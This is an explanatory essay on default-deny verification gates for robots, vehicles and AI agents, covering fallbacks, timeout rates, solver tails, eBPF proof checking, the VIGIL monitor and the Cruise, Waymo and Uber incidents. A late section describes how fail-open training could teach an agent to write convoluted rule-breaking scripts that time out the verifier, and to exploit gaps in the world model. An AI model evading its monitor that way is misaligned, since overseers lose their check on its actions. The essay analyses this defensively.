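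The fallback is a controller that checks the water levels once per time unit. It lets water in until the left-hand tank rises above 0.7 metres, then shuts the inflow until the right-hand tank falls below 0.35 metres. A fixed "off" command could not switch the inflow on and off in response to the water levels.

A gate that checks only proposed actions would miss a violation caused by waiting. For systems like the tanks, the gate should also require a proof that waiting is safe, and start the fallback if it doesn't get one. If the verifier can't prove that either acting or waiting is safe, default denial doesn't help, because refusing to act means waiting, which hasn't been proved safe either. The gate can avoid that situation only by refusing the earlier action that would lead to it.

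### The Cruise collision

A self-driving car that stops in a lane of traffic may block an ambulance or cause another driver to hit it. Pulling over is often better, but it means moving again, possibly just after something has gone wrong. On 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise car seriously injured a pedestrian in San Francisco while pulling over.

*Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, sets out the facts Cruise accepted in an agreement with prosecutors. A human-driven vehicle hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which ran over her and stopped. The car's detection system did not recognise that she was underneath. The car then tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet (about 6 metres).

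Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the software chose a response according to the type of collision. It misclassified this one as a side impact and tried to pull over when it should have stayed where it was. Fox Business's *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that a technical review found the car had also failed to recognise that it was already in the lane next to the kerb.

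Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructs the timing from the investigations that Cruise commissioned:

| Time after impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1.78 seconds | The car came to a stop |
| 1.83 seconds | It began to pull over, reaching up to 7.7 miles per hour |
| 3.8 seconds | A front wheel spun because the trapped pedestrian resisted the car's motion |
| Within 5 seconds | Remote staff connected, with the car already pulling over |
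| 5.8 seconds | The wheel slip triggered a degraded mode, which gradually slowed the car |
| 8.8 seconds | The car stopped for good |

Without the degraded mode, the car might have dragged her for up to 100 feet. The software responded to the wheel slip without identifying its cause.

The collision is relevant here because a manoeuvre meant to reduce risk did further harm, though nothing in these accounts suggests that a proof search timed out. The manoeuvre was supposed to reach a "minimal risk condition", but Koopman points out that this industry term only means a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, not necessarily to the minimum.

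When the car first stopped, its fallback was to stay there. Pulling over was a new action, and a default-deny gate would have required proof that it was safe. This requirement might have prevented the dragging, but only if the world model represented the space under the car as possibly occupied. A gate that relied on the mistaken classification of the collision as a side impact might have approved the manoeuvre.

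Koopman argues that a car should wait briefly for remote help after a collision, despite public pressure not to block roads. Cruise changed its software and told NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, that the updated car would have stayed still. NHTSA closed its investigation with *ODI Resume* (2025). The software change fixes this case, but staying still could be the more dangerous choice in another collision.

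### Fallbacks that run out or get in each other's way

A fallback that is supposed to stay safe forever often lasts only as long as the fuel does. Mehmood and colleagues describe an F-16 model that tracks each aircraft's position, speed, rotation and engine response, but they do not list fuel among its variables. The simulated aircraft can therefore circle forever, while real ones would eventually have to land.

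A gate can account for this by including the remaining fuel or battery charge in the system's state. Suppose a drone has enough charge for 10 minutes and is 6 minutes from its only landing site. If it flies directly away from the site at the same speed for 3 minutes, it will have 7 minutes of charge left but need 9 to return. The gate can permit at most 2 minutes of outward flight, and less if the drone might meet a headwind.

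Software fallbacks can expire too. An agent may be able to undo its changes only until the company deletes a backup, or cancel a payment only until the bank processes it. The gate needs a timer that starts the fallback before it expires, even if the agent hasn't proposed a new action. Otherwise the fallback could expire while the system is waiting for permission.

Several systems may also depend on the same fallback. If two drones plan to use the same landing pad, each plan may be safe only if the other drone doesn't need the pad. A gate can reserve the pad for one drone or check the whole group's plans together, as Mehmood and colleagues do with the aircraft.

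A shared verifier makes simultaneous fallbacks much more likely. Suppose a warehouse has 20 carts and two emergency bays, and each cart has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of needing a bay in any given minute. The chance that three or more need one in the same minute is about 1 in a million. But if all the carts depend on a verifier that fails once every 10,000 minutes, or about once a week, then all 20 needing a bay at the same time is nearly 90 times as likely as that. Having the carts stop in separate places would avoid competition for the bays, though it might block the aisles.

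Agents that hand their work to people can have the same problem. One employee may be able to review a few refused payments, but not hundreds that arrive together when the verifier fails. The number of staff on duty limits how many agents can safely rely on this fallback at once.

### How small risks add up

The safety theorem assumes that an accepted plan is certain to be safe within the world model. If the verifier proves only that the probability of harm is at most ε, each new plan can add to the total risk.

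The cart makes 10 decisions per second, or 288,000 in an eight-hour shift. If ε is one in a million, the total risk for the shift is at most 28.8%, the sum of the limits for each decision. This bound holds even if the risks are not independent. If they were independent and each exactly one in a million, the total would be about 25%. To keep the bound at 1%, the operator would have to set ε at about 1 in 29 million.

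Each new plan adds another ε to the bound on total risk, even if the cart follows it for only 100 milliseconds of the three seconds its proof covers. All of the plan's risk could fall within those 100 milliseconds. A verifier that calculated the risk of each 100-millisecond period separately could give a lower total.

A gate can keep the total risk from growing if it accepts a new plan only when that plan's lifetime risk is no higher than the stored plan's. If the verifier calculates these risks exactly, the total will never exceed the risk of the first plan. Under this rule, however, the cart might never leave its charging bay, because driving is usually riskier than standing still. A more practical rule would be to set a risk budget for the shift and subtract the risk of each move. The gate would have to reserve some of the budget for the fallback, which also carries risk.

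*Inevitable Collision States: a Probabilistic Perspective* adapts the idea of inevitable collisions to obstacles whose future paths are only estimates. Some planners instead limit the probability of a collision and replan often, so that each action relies on fairly recent observations. *A Two-Stage Optimization-based Motion Planner for Safe Urban Driving* acknowledges that this departs from strict inevitable-collision analysis. Frequent replanning can reduce the real risk of each action, but it doesn't prove that the car will always have a way to avoid a collision.

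Even a rare failure can matter across a large fleet. Cruise estimated that its software fault could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. The recall covered the software in 950 vehicles. If each vehicle drove 50,000 miles a year, the fleet would have between about one such collision every two years and nearly five a year.

### Giving up long-term safety for a while

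Some designs let a system continue for a time without proof that it can meet its long-term requirements. *Safe and Resilient Practical Waypoint-following for Autonomous Vehicles* (Lin, Mitsch and colleagues, 2022) describes such a design for a simulated racing car controlled by a neural network. One monitor checks whether the car can still reach its next waypoint within the required speed range. Engineers prove the condition beforehand, so the runtime check is only quick arithmetic. A second monitor uses reachability analysis to look for collisions over a short period.

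| Zone | Collision check | Waypoint check | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Passes | Passes | Continue |
| Yellow | Passes | Fails | Continue, and prepare a recovery target |
| Red | Fails | Passes or fails | Use the fallback controller |

On an L-shaped track, the waypoint monitor raised alarms even though the car stayed close to the centre line. Its simplified model left out wheel slip and some steering corrections. The collision monitor raised no alarms, so the combined system could ignore these small deviations. On two other tracks, without a fallback, the neural network drove off the road, but the complete system brought the car back.

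Allowing the yellow zone reduces unnecessary interventions, but it interrupts the induction behind the safety theorem. In that zone, the software tries commands close to the last safe one, looking for a state to store as a later target. It may not find such a state, and even if it does, the fallback controller only gets as close to it as it can. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that they have not proved the system can always find a safe target. A gate could allow the same temporary deviations with a stronger guarantee if it always kept a permanently safe plan stored and left the yellow zone before that plan stopped being valid.

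### Proving that the fallback works

Maderbacher and colleagues point out that many papers on the traditional Simplex architecture assume that someone has already proved the baseline controller safe. The proof has to cover unlimited time, so the verifier must find a fixpoint, a set of states that the controller will never leave.

A reachability tool finds an invariant set when all the newly computed states lie inside the set it has already covered. But the tool overestimates the reachable states, and the errors can build up until the new set never fits inside the old one. The tool then fails to prove the controller safe, even if it is. When the proof succeeds, the same errors can make the computed recoverable region too small, so the gate switches to the baseline controller more often than necessary.

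Maderbacher and colleagues enlarge the region while the system is running. If the advanced controller proposes a command that would leave the region, the verifier tries to prove that the baseline controller could recover from the resulting state. If it succeeds, it adds that state and all the states the baseline controller could reach from it to the region, so the system doesn't need to repeat the proof for them. The baseline controller can stay in control while the search runs, so a timeout delays the advanced controller without removing the fallback.

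Jäger and colleagues do all the difficult proofs before deployment. They first find a core region in which a path-following controller reliably corrects its errors, then use reachability analysis to find other states from which the controller will return the system to the core. The system can choose between several fallback controllers that recover from different states. At runtime, it only has to look up which proved regions apply, which took 0.028 milliseconds on average and at most 4.13 milliseconds, less than a tenth of the control period.

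## How much useful work default denial blocks

A fallback can keep the cart safe after a refusal, but the cart delivers few boxes if it brakes every few seconds. The amount of useful work a gate blocks depends on its availability, which is the chance that the verifier proves a safe action safe within the time budget. At 90% availability, the gate refuses one safe action in ten.

When dangerous proposals are rare, most refusals can be mistakes. Suppose 99% of the cart's proposals are safe, availability is 90%, and the gate refuses every unsafe proposal. Out of 1,000 proposals, it refuses 99 safe ones and 10 unsafe ones, so about 91% of its refusals are false rejections.

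### Refusals that more time would prevent

Some false rejections are timeouts, in which the verifier would have found a proof if it had run longer. Others would happen however long it ran, because its approximation is too coarse or the specification or world model is stricter than necessary.

Availability, the share of safe actions the system allows, is c × F, where c is the share of safe actions the verifier can eventually prove safe and F is the share of those proofs it finishes within the time budget. If c is 95% and F is 90%, availability is 85.5%. Unlimited computing time would raise it only to 95%.

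Operators can estimate how much useful work is lost to timeouts, and how much to the verifier's limits, by rerunning a sample of refused proposals overnight with a much longer time limit. If the rerun finds a proof, more time would have prevented the original refusal. If it doesn't, the action may be unsafe, or it may be safe but the verifier can't prove it.

Both kinds of false rejection occur in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. eBPF lets users load small programs into the kernel, for example to filter network traffic. The kernel first runs a verifier, which must establish that the program uses memory safely and always terminates. If the verifier can't do so, the kernel rejects the whole program by default.

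The eBPF verifier follows the paths a program could take and stops after processing a fixed number of instructions, a limit kernel developers raised to one million in 2019. An instruction counts every time the verifier processes it. A program with 20 yes-or-no branches in a row can have over a million paths, so the verifier tries to skip any path that leads to a situation it has already covered. If it can't skip enough of them, it may reject a short, safe program that it would have accepted with a higher limit.

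*Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) describes a safe program that the verifier would reject however large its budget. The program writes two records, one after the other, into an 800-byte buffer. The first takes up u bytes, and the program limits the second to the remaining 800 − u, so together they always fit. But the verifier keeps a separate range for each number. It calculates that the second record starts somewhere between byte 0 and byte 800 and is between 0 and 800 bytes long. By adding the two maximums, it finds that the program might write as far as byte 1,600, so it rejects the program.

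A verifier may accept a program but reject an equivalent version of it, and a compiler may produce the rejected version without the developer's knowledge. *Rex* (2025) attributes such rejections to a mismatch between what a programming language leads developers to expect and what the verifier requires.

### Heavy-tailed searches

Solvers finish many queries almost at once but take extremely long on a few. Gomes, Selman and Crato studied this pattern in the 1990s. As *The Potential of Restarts for ProbSAT* (2019) recounts, Gomes and colleagues found that a power law describes the run times of many such searches very well. A power law has a heavy tail, so the chance that a search is still running falls more slowly over time than under any exponential law.

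To see how this affects a gate, suppose the chance that a search takes longer than t milliseconds is t^(−0.5). This formula is illustrative, not measured from a particular solver. The table compares it with an exponential distribution that has the same failure rate with a 100-millisecond timeout.

| Time budget | Unfinished, heavy tail | Unfinished, exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 100 ms | 10% | 10% |
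| 200 ms | 7.1% | 1% |
| 400 ms | 5% | 0.01% |
| 1 second | 3.2% | 1 in 10 billion |
| 10 seconds | 1% | Practically none |

Under the heavy-tailed distribution, half of all searches finish within 4 milliseconds, so an engineer who tried a few dozen queries might think a 100-millisecond budget is generous. Doubling the budget prevents only 29% of timeouts, whatever its current size. A processor ten times as fast would reduce the cart's failure rate from 10% to 3.2%.

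The average search would use 19 of the 100 milliseconds, including searches that time out. The verifier could therefore be idle most of the time and still miss one deadline in ten.

Restarting a search can help if the delay comes from the solver's random choices, such as the order in which it tries variables. In the example, two 50-millisecond attempts with different random choices would each fail 14% of the time. If the failures were independent, both would fail 2% of the time, compared with 10% for a single 100-millisecond search. If the query itself is hard, both attempts will probably fail.

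Estimates of how much restarts help vary. *The Potential of Restarts for ProbSAT* reports that Gomes and colleagues' restart strategy effectively removed the heavy tail of long run times, but estimates that restarts speed up ProbSAT, a newer solver, by a factor of only about 1.4. *Restart method and exponential acceleration of random 3-SAT instances resolutions* analyses an older search algorithm on random logic problems. The algorithm's run times varied about as much between repeated runs on one problem as between different problems. On large problems with N variables, restarts reduced the work from roughly 2^(0.035N) to 2^(0.011N).

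These restart results are about finding a solution, though, which in the usual safety query is a violation. A lucky start may save much less work when the solver must prove that no violation exists. ProbSAT cannot prove this because it only searches for solutions.

### From single actions to whole tasks

Even a low refusal rate per action makes a refusal likely over a long task. If each action independently has a 99% chance of being proved in time, a task of 100 actions has a 37% chance of finishing without a refusal. For 99% of such tasks to avoid a refusal, the gate would have to prove 99.99% of actions in time. In the heavy-tailed example, that would require a time limit of almost 28 hours per action.

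An agent can sometimes finish a task after a refusal. If it recovers from nine refusals in ten, about 90% of those 100-action tasks succeed. This figure assumes that refusals are independent, but often they are not, because whatever made one proof hard is still there for the next.

*MASTA* (Xiao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) provides some data from offline work on how often a prover times out. Its language-model agents turn written descriptions of security protocols into formal models and check the models with the Tamarin prover. Each call to the prover could run for up to 300 seconds, and 29 of 1,567 calls (1.85%) timed out.

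Timeouts affected 14 of the 149 tasks, or 9.4%, with about two timeouts in each. If timeouts were independent, they would have affected about 18% of tasks, given an average of 10.5 calls per task. The difference may be partly because some tasks needed many more calls than others. But in one task that Xiao and colleagues describe, two different checks on the same model timed out one after the other. After an agent rewrote the model three times, the checks finished in 254 and 129 seconds.

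All 14 tasks finished, and the responsible agent resolved 93% of the timeouts within its own turn. An agent at a runtime gate would probably do worse, because the benchmark's protocols came from models that Tamarin could verify automatically within ten minutes, and no action was on hold until the proof finished. The agents also recovered by changing the formal model. A gate can't allow that, because an agent that could edit the world model could make a dangerous action look safe. The agent should have to change the proposed action instead.

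Clustering let more of these tasks avoid timeouts, but clustering can be much worse for a machine that relies on a stored plan. Suppose 10% of searches time out, and the cart can follow its plan through four timeouts in a row but brakes after a fifth. If the timeouts are independent, the cart brakes two or three times in an eight-hour shift.

Suppose the overall rate is still 10%, but a timeout has an 80% chance of following another timeout, perhaps because the same people are still in the aisle. The cart then brakes about 2,400 times in a shift, or once every 12 seconds. Operators therefore need to measure how long runs of timeouts last as well as how often timeouts occur.

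### A racing car that mostly used its backup

In one set of experiments with small racing cars, the backup controller did most of the driving on the real track, and timeouts explain little of it. Musau, Hamilton and colleagues tested one-tenth-scale F1/10 cars in *On Using Real-Time Reachability for the Safety Assurance of Machine Learning Controllers*. A learned controller normally steers. Every 50 milliseconds, the verifier computes where the car could go in the next second if it kept the same controls. If the car might hit something, the simpler backup controller takes over.

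The learned controller regains control only after its behaviour has passed the check for 25 periods in a row, or 1.25 seconds. This avoids rapid switching between controllers, but it means each refusal blocks the learned controller for longer. If 1% of checks failed at random, the learned controller would drive about 77% of the time. If 10% failed, it would drive less than 7% of the time.

Musau and colleagues ran 1,440 simulations of up to a minute each, then 80 tests with a real car. The table shows the average share of time that each learned controller drove. The real-car figures come from tests in which the verifier had 25 milliseconds.

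| Learned controller | Speed | Simulated, no obstacles | Simulated, six cones | Real car, no obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, imitation learning | 0.5 m/s | 94% | 78% | 12% |
| | 1.0 m/s | 79% | 54% | 10% |
| Laser sensor, imitation learning | 0.5 m/s | 99% | 83% | 24% |
| | 1.0 m/s | 95% | 61% | 14% |
| Laser sensor, reinforcement learning | 0.5 m/s | 50% | 43% | 26% |
| | 1.0 m/s | 11% | 13% | 10% |
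| Laser sensor, simpler reinforcement learning | 0.5 m/s | 69% | 67% | 21% |
| | 1.0 m/s | 50% | 46% | 24% |

On the real car, the verifier missed fewer than 2% of its deadlines. Raising its time limit from 10 to 25 milliseconds increased the learned controllers' average share of the driving from 15.5% to 17.7%, a small change given just five runs in each setting. With the 25-millisecond limit, the verifier usually stopped after about 10 milliseconds. By then it had often refined its calculation as far as its numerical precision allowed and still could not prove the action safe.

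The real track was mostly less than a metre wide, so a car that held its steering for a full second would often reach a wall. But the controller could change the steering 20 times in that second. Musau and colleagues suggest modelling those later decisions, though for the camera-based controller this would require predicting the images it would see.

Some of the refusals may have been correct, because the controllers had learned to drive in simulation and did not adapt well to the real car. The figures therefore measure how much driving the learned controllers lost, but not how many refusals were wrong.

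Frequent intervention did not guarantee safety either. The real car never crashed, but collisions occurred in 93 of the simulations, and the researchers had not verified the safety controller.

### Delays outside the solver

A software gate can spend most of its time on work other than the proof search. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) checks an agent's tool calls against the written rules that come with its "skills", packages of instructions and tools. A language model translates the rules into a formal policy, using the names of the tools and arguments that have appeared in the run so far. A solver then checks the record of the run against the policy.

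The process averaged 4.38 seconds over 152 recorded runs. The single call to the language model took 4.05 seconds of this (92.5%) and the solver took 0.27 seconds, so an instantaneous solver would save only about 6% of the time.

Li and colleagues describe the overhead as "effectively free" because an ordinary command from a coding agent averages 4 to 6 seconds. But a gate that repeated the translation before each command would roughly double that time. They suggest storing the translated policy for each skill, which would leave about a third of a second per check. Since the translation depends on names from the run, the gate might have to translate the policy again whenever the agent used an unfamiliar tool.

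The translation step also caused false alarms. VIGIL flagged 8 of the 80 harmless runs, which Li and colleagues attribute to policies that were broader than the original rules. In one case, a rule restricted bulk calendar changes, but the translation left out the word "bulk", so the monitor flagged the agent for moving a single event, an error that a faster solver would not have prevented.

A stricter gate does not necessarily catch more violations. Progent, which turns a policy into a list of permitted tool calls, flagged 47 of the 80 harmless runs because the written policies rarely list every safe command, file path and argument. It caught only 40 of the 72 violations, while VIGIL caught 69.

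### Many cautious requests at once

A gate that works on an ordinary day can fail when every machine needs help at the same time. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco affected up to 130,000 electricity customers and turned off traffic lights across much of the city. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes driverless Waymo taxis stopped in the street with their hazard lights flashing.

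Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation before they proceed. On one Saturday, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions, and so many requested confirmation at once that a backlog formed. Some of the resulting delays added to the congestion. Waymo paused its service in the area and directed the cars to pull over and park.

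The account describes confirmation checks, not a proof search. Waymo had introduced the checks as a precaution during its early deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. After the power cut, the company began giving its cars more information about regional outages so that they could more decisively cross junctions where the traffic lights were out. It has not published how many requests the cars made or how long they waited.

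A shared verifier could develop a backlog in the same way. Suppose it can answer 10 queries per second and normally receives 8. If an unusual event raises this to 15, the backlog grows by 5 every second. After a minute, 300 queries are waiting, and a new one waits 30 seconds. If the verifier answers them in order, nearly every proof for a cart arrives after its 100-millisecond deadline, and availability falls almost to zero even though the verifier is running constantly. If it discards expired queries instead, it can still answer about two-thirds of new ones in time, provided the event has not also made the queries harder to answer.

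### Easier questions and reusable proofs

Designers can reduce the amount of useful work that default denial blocks without permitting any unproved action. They can use anytime bounds, cascades of quick checks, and a restricted policy language that keeps verification problems decidable.

Li and colleagues give two examples from access control: Cedar, a language for writing rules about who may do what, and Zelkova, which uses a solver to analyse the access rules of cloud services. They point out that these languages judge one request at a time, so the languages are a poor fit for rules about the order of an agent's actions, such as a requirement to validate a file before using it.

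A restricted language also lets designers do the hard proofs before deployment. Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) introduces a tool that uses Z3 to check policies written in the company's Common Expression Language. A developer can ask it to prove that no request can put a privileged program into production without approval or an administrator's involvement. If the policy allows such a request, the tool produces an example. Once the policy passes, the gate only has to evaluate it for each request, without a proof search.

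If a possible violation depends on a custom function that the tool has no model for, the tool reports "Inconclusive" and does not interrupt the release. A team that wants default denial would have to make this result stop the release. Google also lets developers limit how deeply the tool examines nested data, to control the amount of computation, so they need to know whether a proof covers data beyond that limit.

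A gate can also reuse proofs. The verifier might prove once that the cart can safely drive at 1 metre per second whenever nothing is within 5 metres and the floor is dry. From then on, the gate only has to check those conditions. For a payment, the stored proof might cover any approved payee and any invoice up to £500. The gate must discard a stored proof if a change to the world model or specification affects it.

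Reusing stored proofs may prevent few timeouts even when most proposals match one. Suppose 80% of proposals match. If matching and non-matching proposals would both time out 10% of the time without reuse, reuse cuts the overall rate from 10% to 2%. But if the verifier always proved the matching proposals quickly anyway, reuse saves computing time without preventing any timeouts. Designers should therefore store proofs for situations that are both common and hard to verify.

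### Smaller proposals and several solvers

The system that proposes actions can submit a simpler alternative alongside its first choice. If the cart submits a fast move and a slow one together, the gate can allow the fast move if its proof finishes in time, or the slow move if only that proof does. Waiting for the fast move to time out before checking the slow one may leave too little time for the second check.

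Sometimes the verifier lacks a fact rather than time. In *Active Epistemic Control for Query-Efficient Verified Planning* (Qu, 2026), an agent looks for the missing fact before it commits to a plan. For example, an agent that needs an apple from a fridge may have to check whether the apple is there. A learned model can predict missing facts, but the agent uses the predictions only to discard unpromising plans. The verifier accepts a plan based only on facts the agent has observed or facts that follow from those observations.

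Qu's verifier uses sound but incomplete rules, so it may reject good plans or prompt unnecessary observations. He says this reduces efficiency but not correctness. However, the agent has only 50 steps per task in his household tests, so enough extra observations could make it run out of steps and fail. Some observations also change the world, such as opening a container, so a gate would need to check those too.

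Operators can also run several solvers on the same query and accept the first proof. If two solvers each fail on 10% of queries and their failures are independent, both fail on only 1%. If they split one processor's time equally, each gets 50 milliseconds. In the heavy-tailed example, both would then fail on 2% of queries, still far fewer than the 10% for one solver using the whole processor.

Solvers that use similar methods often fail on the same queries, so running a second copy of a solver with different settings may solve few additional queries. As in a cascade, every solver must be sound unless a separate program checks its proofs.

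### Proofs from the proposer

Some recent work on eBPF moves the search for a proof to the person or program making the request. An early outline by Sun for the Linux Plumbers Conference proposes keeping the kernel's existing analysis and using a more precise method only where that analysis is too coarse. A program outside the kernel finds the proof, and the kernel checks it in time proportional to the proof's length.

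Hao Sun and Zhendong Su developed the idea in *Prove It to the Kernel* (2025). As Cai and colleagues describe the method, when the kernel's verifier cannot show that a step is safe, it pauses and writes a formula stating that the program reaches this step and the safety condition fails. A solver outside the kernel then tries to prove that the formula has no solution. If the kernel accepts the proof, the verifier continues.

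For the program with two records, the proof has 33 steps and takes up 852 bytes. Its central step is u + (800 − u) = 800, which the verifier's separate ranges could not express. In a related project, Proof-Carrying BPF, the compiler produces the proofs in advance and includes them with the program. Cai and colleagues report that the two projects have let the kernel accept thousands of safe programs that it used to reject.

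The kernel still denies by default, but to reduce false rejections it now also relies on a proof checker of about 5,000 lines of code. Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in this checker when they tried to describe it formally. It accepted some proof steps without checking them, and some of its algebraic rules were wrong. The team showed that an attacker could forge a proof and get an unsafe program into the kernel.

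The replacement checker, Keel, comes with a machine-checked proof that it accepts a certificate only if the formula has no solution. It also has a proof that its running time and memory use grow at most in proportion to input size, so nobody can stall the kernel with a crafted certificate. On 1,891 test certificates, Keel accepted every one that the old checker accepted and 16 more valid ones, and inside the kernel it was 1.3 times as fast overall. Its guarantee still depends on the verifier generating the right formula and the compiler translating Keel correctly.

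Loading a program into the kernel can usually wait for such a proof, but the cart can't delay its next move that long. If a language model had to write the cart's proof, one call as long as VIGIL's translation step would take about 40 cycles. The cart would need such proofs before setting out, and they would have to be general enough to cover the situations it might meet in the aisles.

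## Pressure to loosen the gate

People who work with a gate notice its mistakes more easily than its successes. When it stops the cart needlessly, the warehouse staff see a stationary cart and a late order. They see much the same thing when it prevents a collision, because the collision never happens. If nine refusals in ten are false rejections, as in the earlier example with 90% availability, the staff will soon expect the next one to be a mistake too.

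Customers whose orders arrive late add to the pressure, as do competitors whose carts have no gate. Dalrymple's thesis includes a simple game-theoretic model of such competition between AI developers. In the model, whether rivals would agree to use powerful AI only with quantitative guarantees depends on how long the research takes and how much profit the guarded systems earn in the meantime. He thought they might agree if the research took less than 15 years and the guarded systems captured more than 5% of the value of unconstrained AI. A gate that blocks nearly all useful work would fall below that 5% threshold.

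### What operators can change

Some changes reduce false rejections while every permitted action still has a proof. Others let actions through on an assumption.

| Change | Does every permitted action still have a proof? | What the operator gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Longer time budget or faster verifier | Yes, of the same claim | Time or money |
| Higher limit on the probability of harm | Yes, of a weaker claim | Some safety, by a stated amount |
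| Narrower world model | Yes, under stronger assumptions | Protection in the cases the model now leaves out |
| Permission after a timeout | No | Any proof for the actions that are hardest to check |
| Human override | No | The proof, in exchange for a person's judgement |
| Exemption for a type of action | No | Any check on that type |

A longer time budget is the safest of these changes, provided the answer still arrives before the deadline. Linux developers made this kind of change when they raised the eBPF verifier's instruction limit.

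A higher risk limit also keeps the proofs, but may make them much less useful. With a limit of one in a million per decision, the bound on the cart's total risk for a shift was already 28.8%. If the operator raises the limit to one in 100,000, the individual limits add up to more than 100%. The log would still list a proof for every move, but the proofs would no longer guarantee anything about the shift as a whole.

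A narrower world model may be more accurate, or it may hide an unsupported assumption. Suppose the model allows pedestrians to leap sideways at sprinting speed, and engineers replace that speed with one based on measurements of people in the warehouse. The new proofs are about as trustworthy as the measurements. But if the engineers simply lower the speed until the gate stops refusing actions, they have assumed that nobody moves faster. Every permitted action has a proof in both cases, so engineers have to judge the change by whether the evidence would justify it even if the gate's refusals were not a problem.

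A relaxed limit or model can be harder to notice than a gate that fails open. A gate that allows an action after a timeout leaves a record of an action without a proof, but actions allowed under a changed model still have proofs, so the record looks the same as before.

### The expected harm of failing open

Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions a day, 2% of the checks time out, and 1% of the timed-out actions are unsafe. A gate that fails open lets through 10,000 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 2 unsafe actions a day on average, or about 730 a year. If the actions are independent, no unsafe actions get through on about 13% of days.

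Default-deny blocks those two actions along with 198 safe ones. If each false rejection costs the company £20 in staff time, failing open saves £3,960 a day. Failing open is cheaper overall if the average loss from an unsafe action is less than £1,980. That might be true of small payments, but not of a cart that could injure someone. A risk-dependent rule therefore fails open only for low-risk actions.

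The 1% figure is the hardest number in the calculation to estimate. Even if the operator reran 200 randomly chosen timeouts overnight and the verifier proved them all safe, the true share of unsafe actions among timeouts could still be as high as 1.5% at 95% confidence, or three unsafe actions a day.

### Why timed-out actions are not a random sample

Actions that time out can be unsafe much more often than proposals overall, so an operator who applies the overall rate to timeouts may badly underestimate the risk of failing open. Suppose 100 of 10,000 daily proposals (1%) are unsafe, and the verifier times out on 200 proposals (2%), 20 of them unsafe. The operator would expect failing open to let through 2 unsafe actions a day, which is 1% of the timeouts, but it would let through 20, which is 10%.

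Unsafe actions may time out more often than safe ones because a sound verifier can never prove them safe. The verifier can reach an answer only by finding a violation, which can take a long time if the violation depends on a rare combination of events. Situations that are hard to check can also be dangerous. For example, a crowded aisle increases both the number of cases the verifier must consider and the risk that the cart will hit someone.

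The opposite bias is also possible. If most violations are obvious, the verifier refutes unsafe actions quickly, and most timeouts occur on safe actions with long proofs. Operators have to measure which bias their own system has.

Timeouts in existing software often have a specific cause. Styra's *fail open mitigation* gives advice on Open Policy Agent (OPA), a program that checks requests against written policies. An inefficient policy can make OPA miss its deadline, for example by going through a very large set of data. The largest requests may then be the ones that go unchecked. Attackers can also deliberately send requests that are slow to check.

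### What a system may learn from the gate

Dalrymple proposes using the verifier during training as well as in deployment. A method called shielding makes training more efficient by preventing the system from trying actions that the verifier would reject. Developers can also train a neural network to be easy to verify, or train it further on cases where the verifier found a violation.

Under default-deny, such training should favour actions that are easy to prove. This is mostly helpful, since a cart that leaves wide margins needs less computation and is probably safer. But the system may also learn to prefer places where the world model is wrong. If the model leaves out glass doors, routes past them look empty, and the proofs for those routes finish quickly. The cart could then drive near glass doors more often than it would without the training. It may also learn to do very little if the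 training doesn't reward useful work enough.

Worse, fail-open training rewards rule-breaking scripts that are too convoluted for the verifier to check in time. Suppose an agent can finish a task with a compliant script that works half the time, or with a script that breaks a rule but always works if it runs. The verifier refutes the forbidden script when the agent writes it plainly. When the agent writes it in a convoluted way, the verifier times out on 60% of attempts and refutes the rest. Under fail-open, the convoluted script succeeds 60% of the time and the compliant one 50%, so training for success favours the convoluted script. Under default-deny, the convoluted script never runs. The agent doesn't need to intend to deceive, because training reinforces whatever worked.

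This prediction follows from how reward-based training works, and the cases below don't test it. If it is right, an estimate of the harm from timeouts becomes unreliable as soon as developers retrain the system against a gate that fails open.

### Uber's one-second delay

The following cases show what people change when a safety check interrupts too often or returns no result, though none of them involved a proof search.

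On 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Uber had designed the software to hold back emergency braking for one second after it detected a hazard. During this "action suppression", the software checked the hazard and looked for another path, and the human operator could take over. Uber said it added the delay because it was concerned that false alarms could cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres.

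| Time before impact | Speed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds | 44 mph | Radar detected the pedestrian, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 seconds | 44–45 mph | The classification kept changing, and each change discarded the record of her movement |
| 1.2 seconds | 43 mph | The software recognised an emergency and began the delay, without alerting the operator |
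| 0.2 seconds | 40.5 mph | The delay ended, an alarm sounded, and the software began a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 seconds | 39 mph | The operator took the steering wheel |

After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. By then hard braking couldn't prevent it, and Uber had not designed the software to brake hard just to make a crash less severe.

Without the delay, the car would have started braking 1.2 seconds before impact. A rough calculation from the NTSB's figures suggests that it would then have hit the pedestrian at about 35 mph under the software's limits at the time, which included a limit on how quickly braking could build up. With the faster build-up that Uber allowed later, the speed would have been a little under 25 mph.

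Uber relied on the operator to be attentive during the delay, but she was watching a television show on her phone. A few months earlier, Uber had reduced the staff in each car from two people to one. It had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking during tests to avoid possible radar interference. Each decision had a practical reason, but together they left little to stop the car if the software delayed its response.

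The NTSB accepted that a brief suppression may be reasonable in a system under development, where false alarms are expected. It objected that the suppression, combined with the decision not to use braking to soften a crash, removed layers of protection. Uber's test cars had already driven the route about 50,000 times, so a long record without a disaster did not show that the design was safe.

Uber later shortened the delay in stages, testing the effect, and then removed it. It reported no increase in false alarms. However, by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph instead of 45, so this doesn't show that the delay had been unnecessary at the higher speed.

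### Certificates that a browser cannot check

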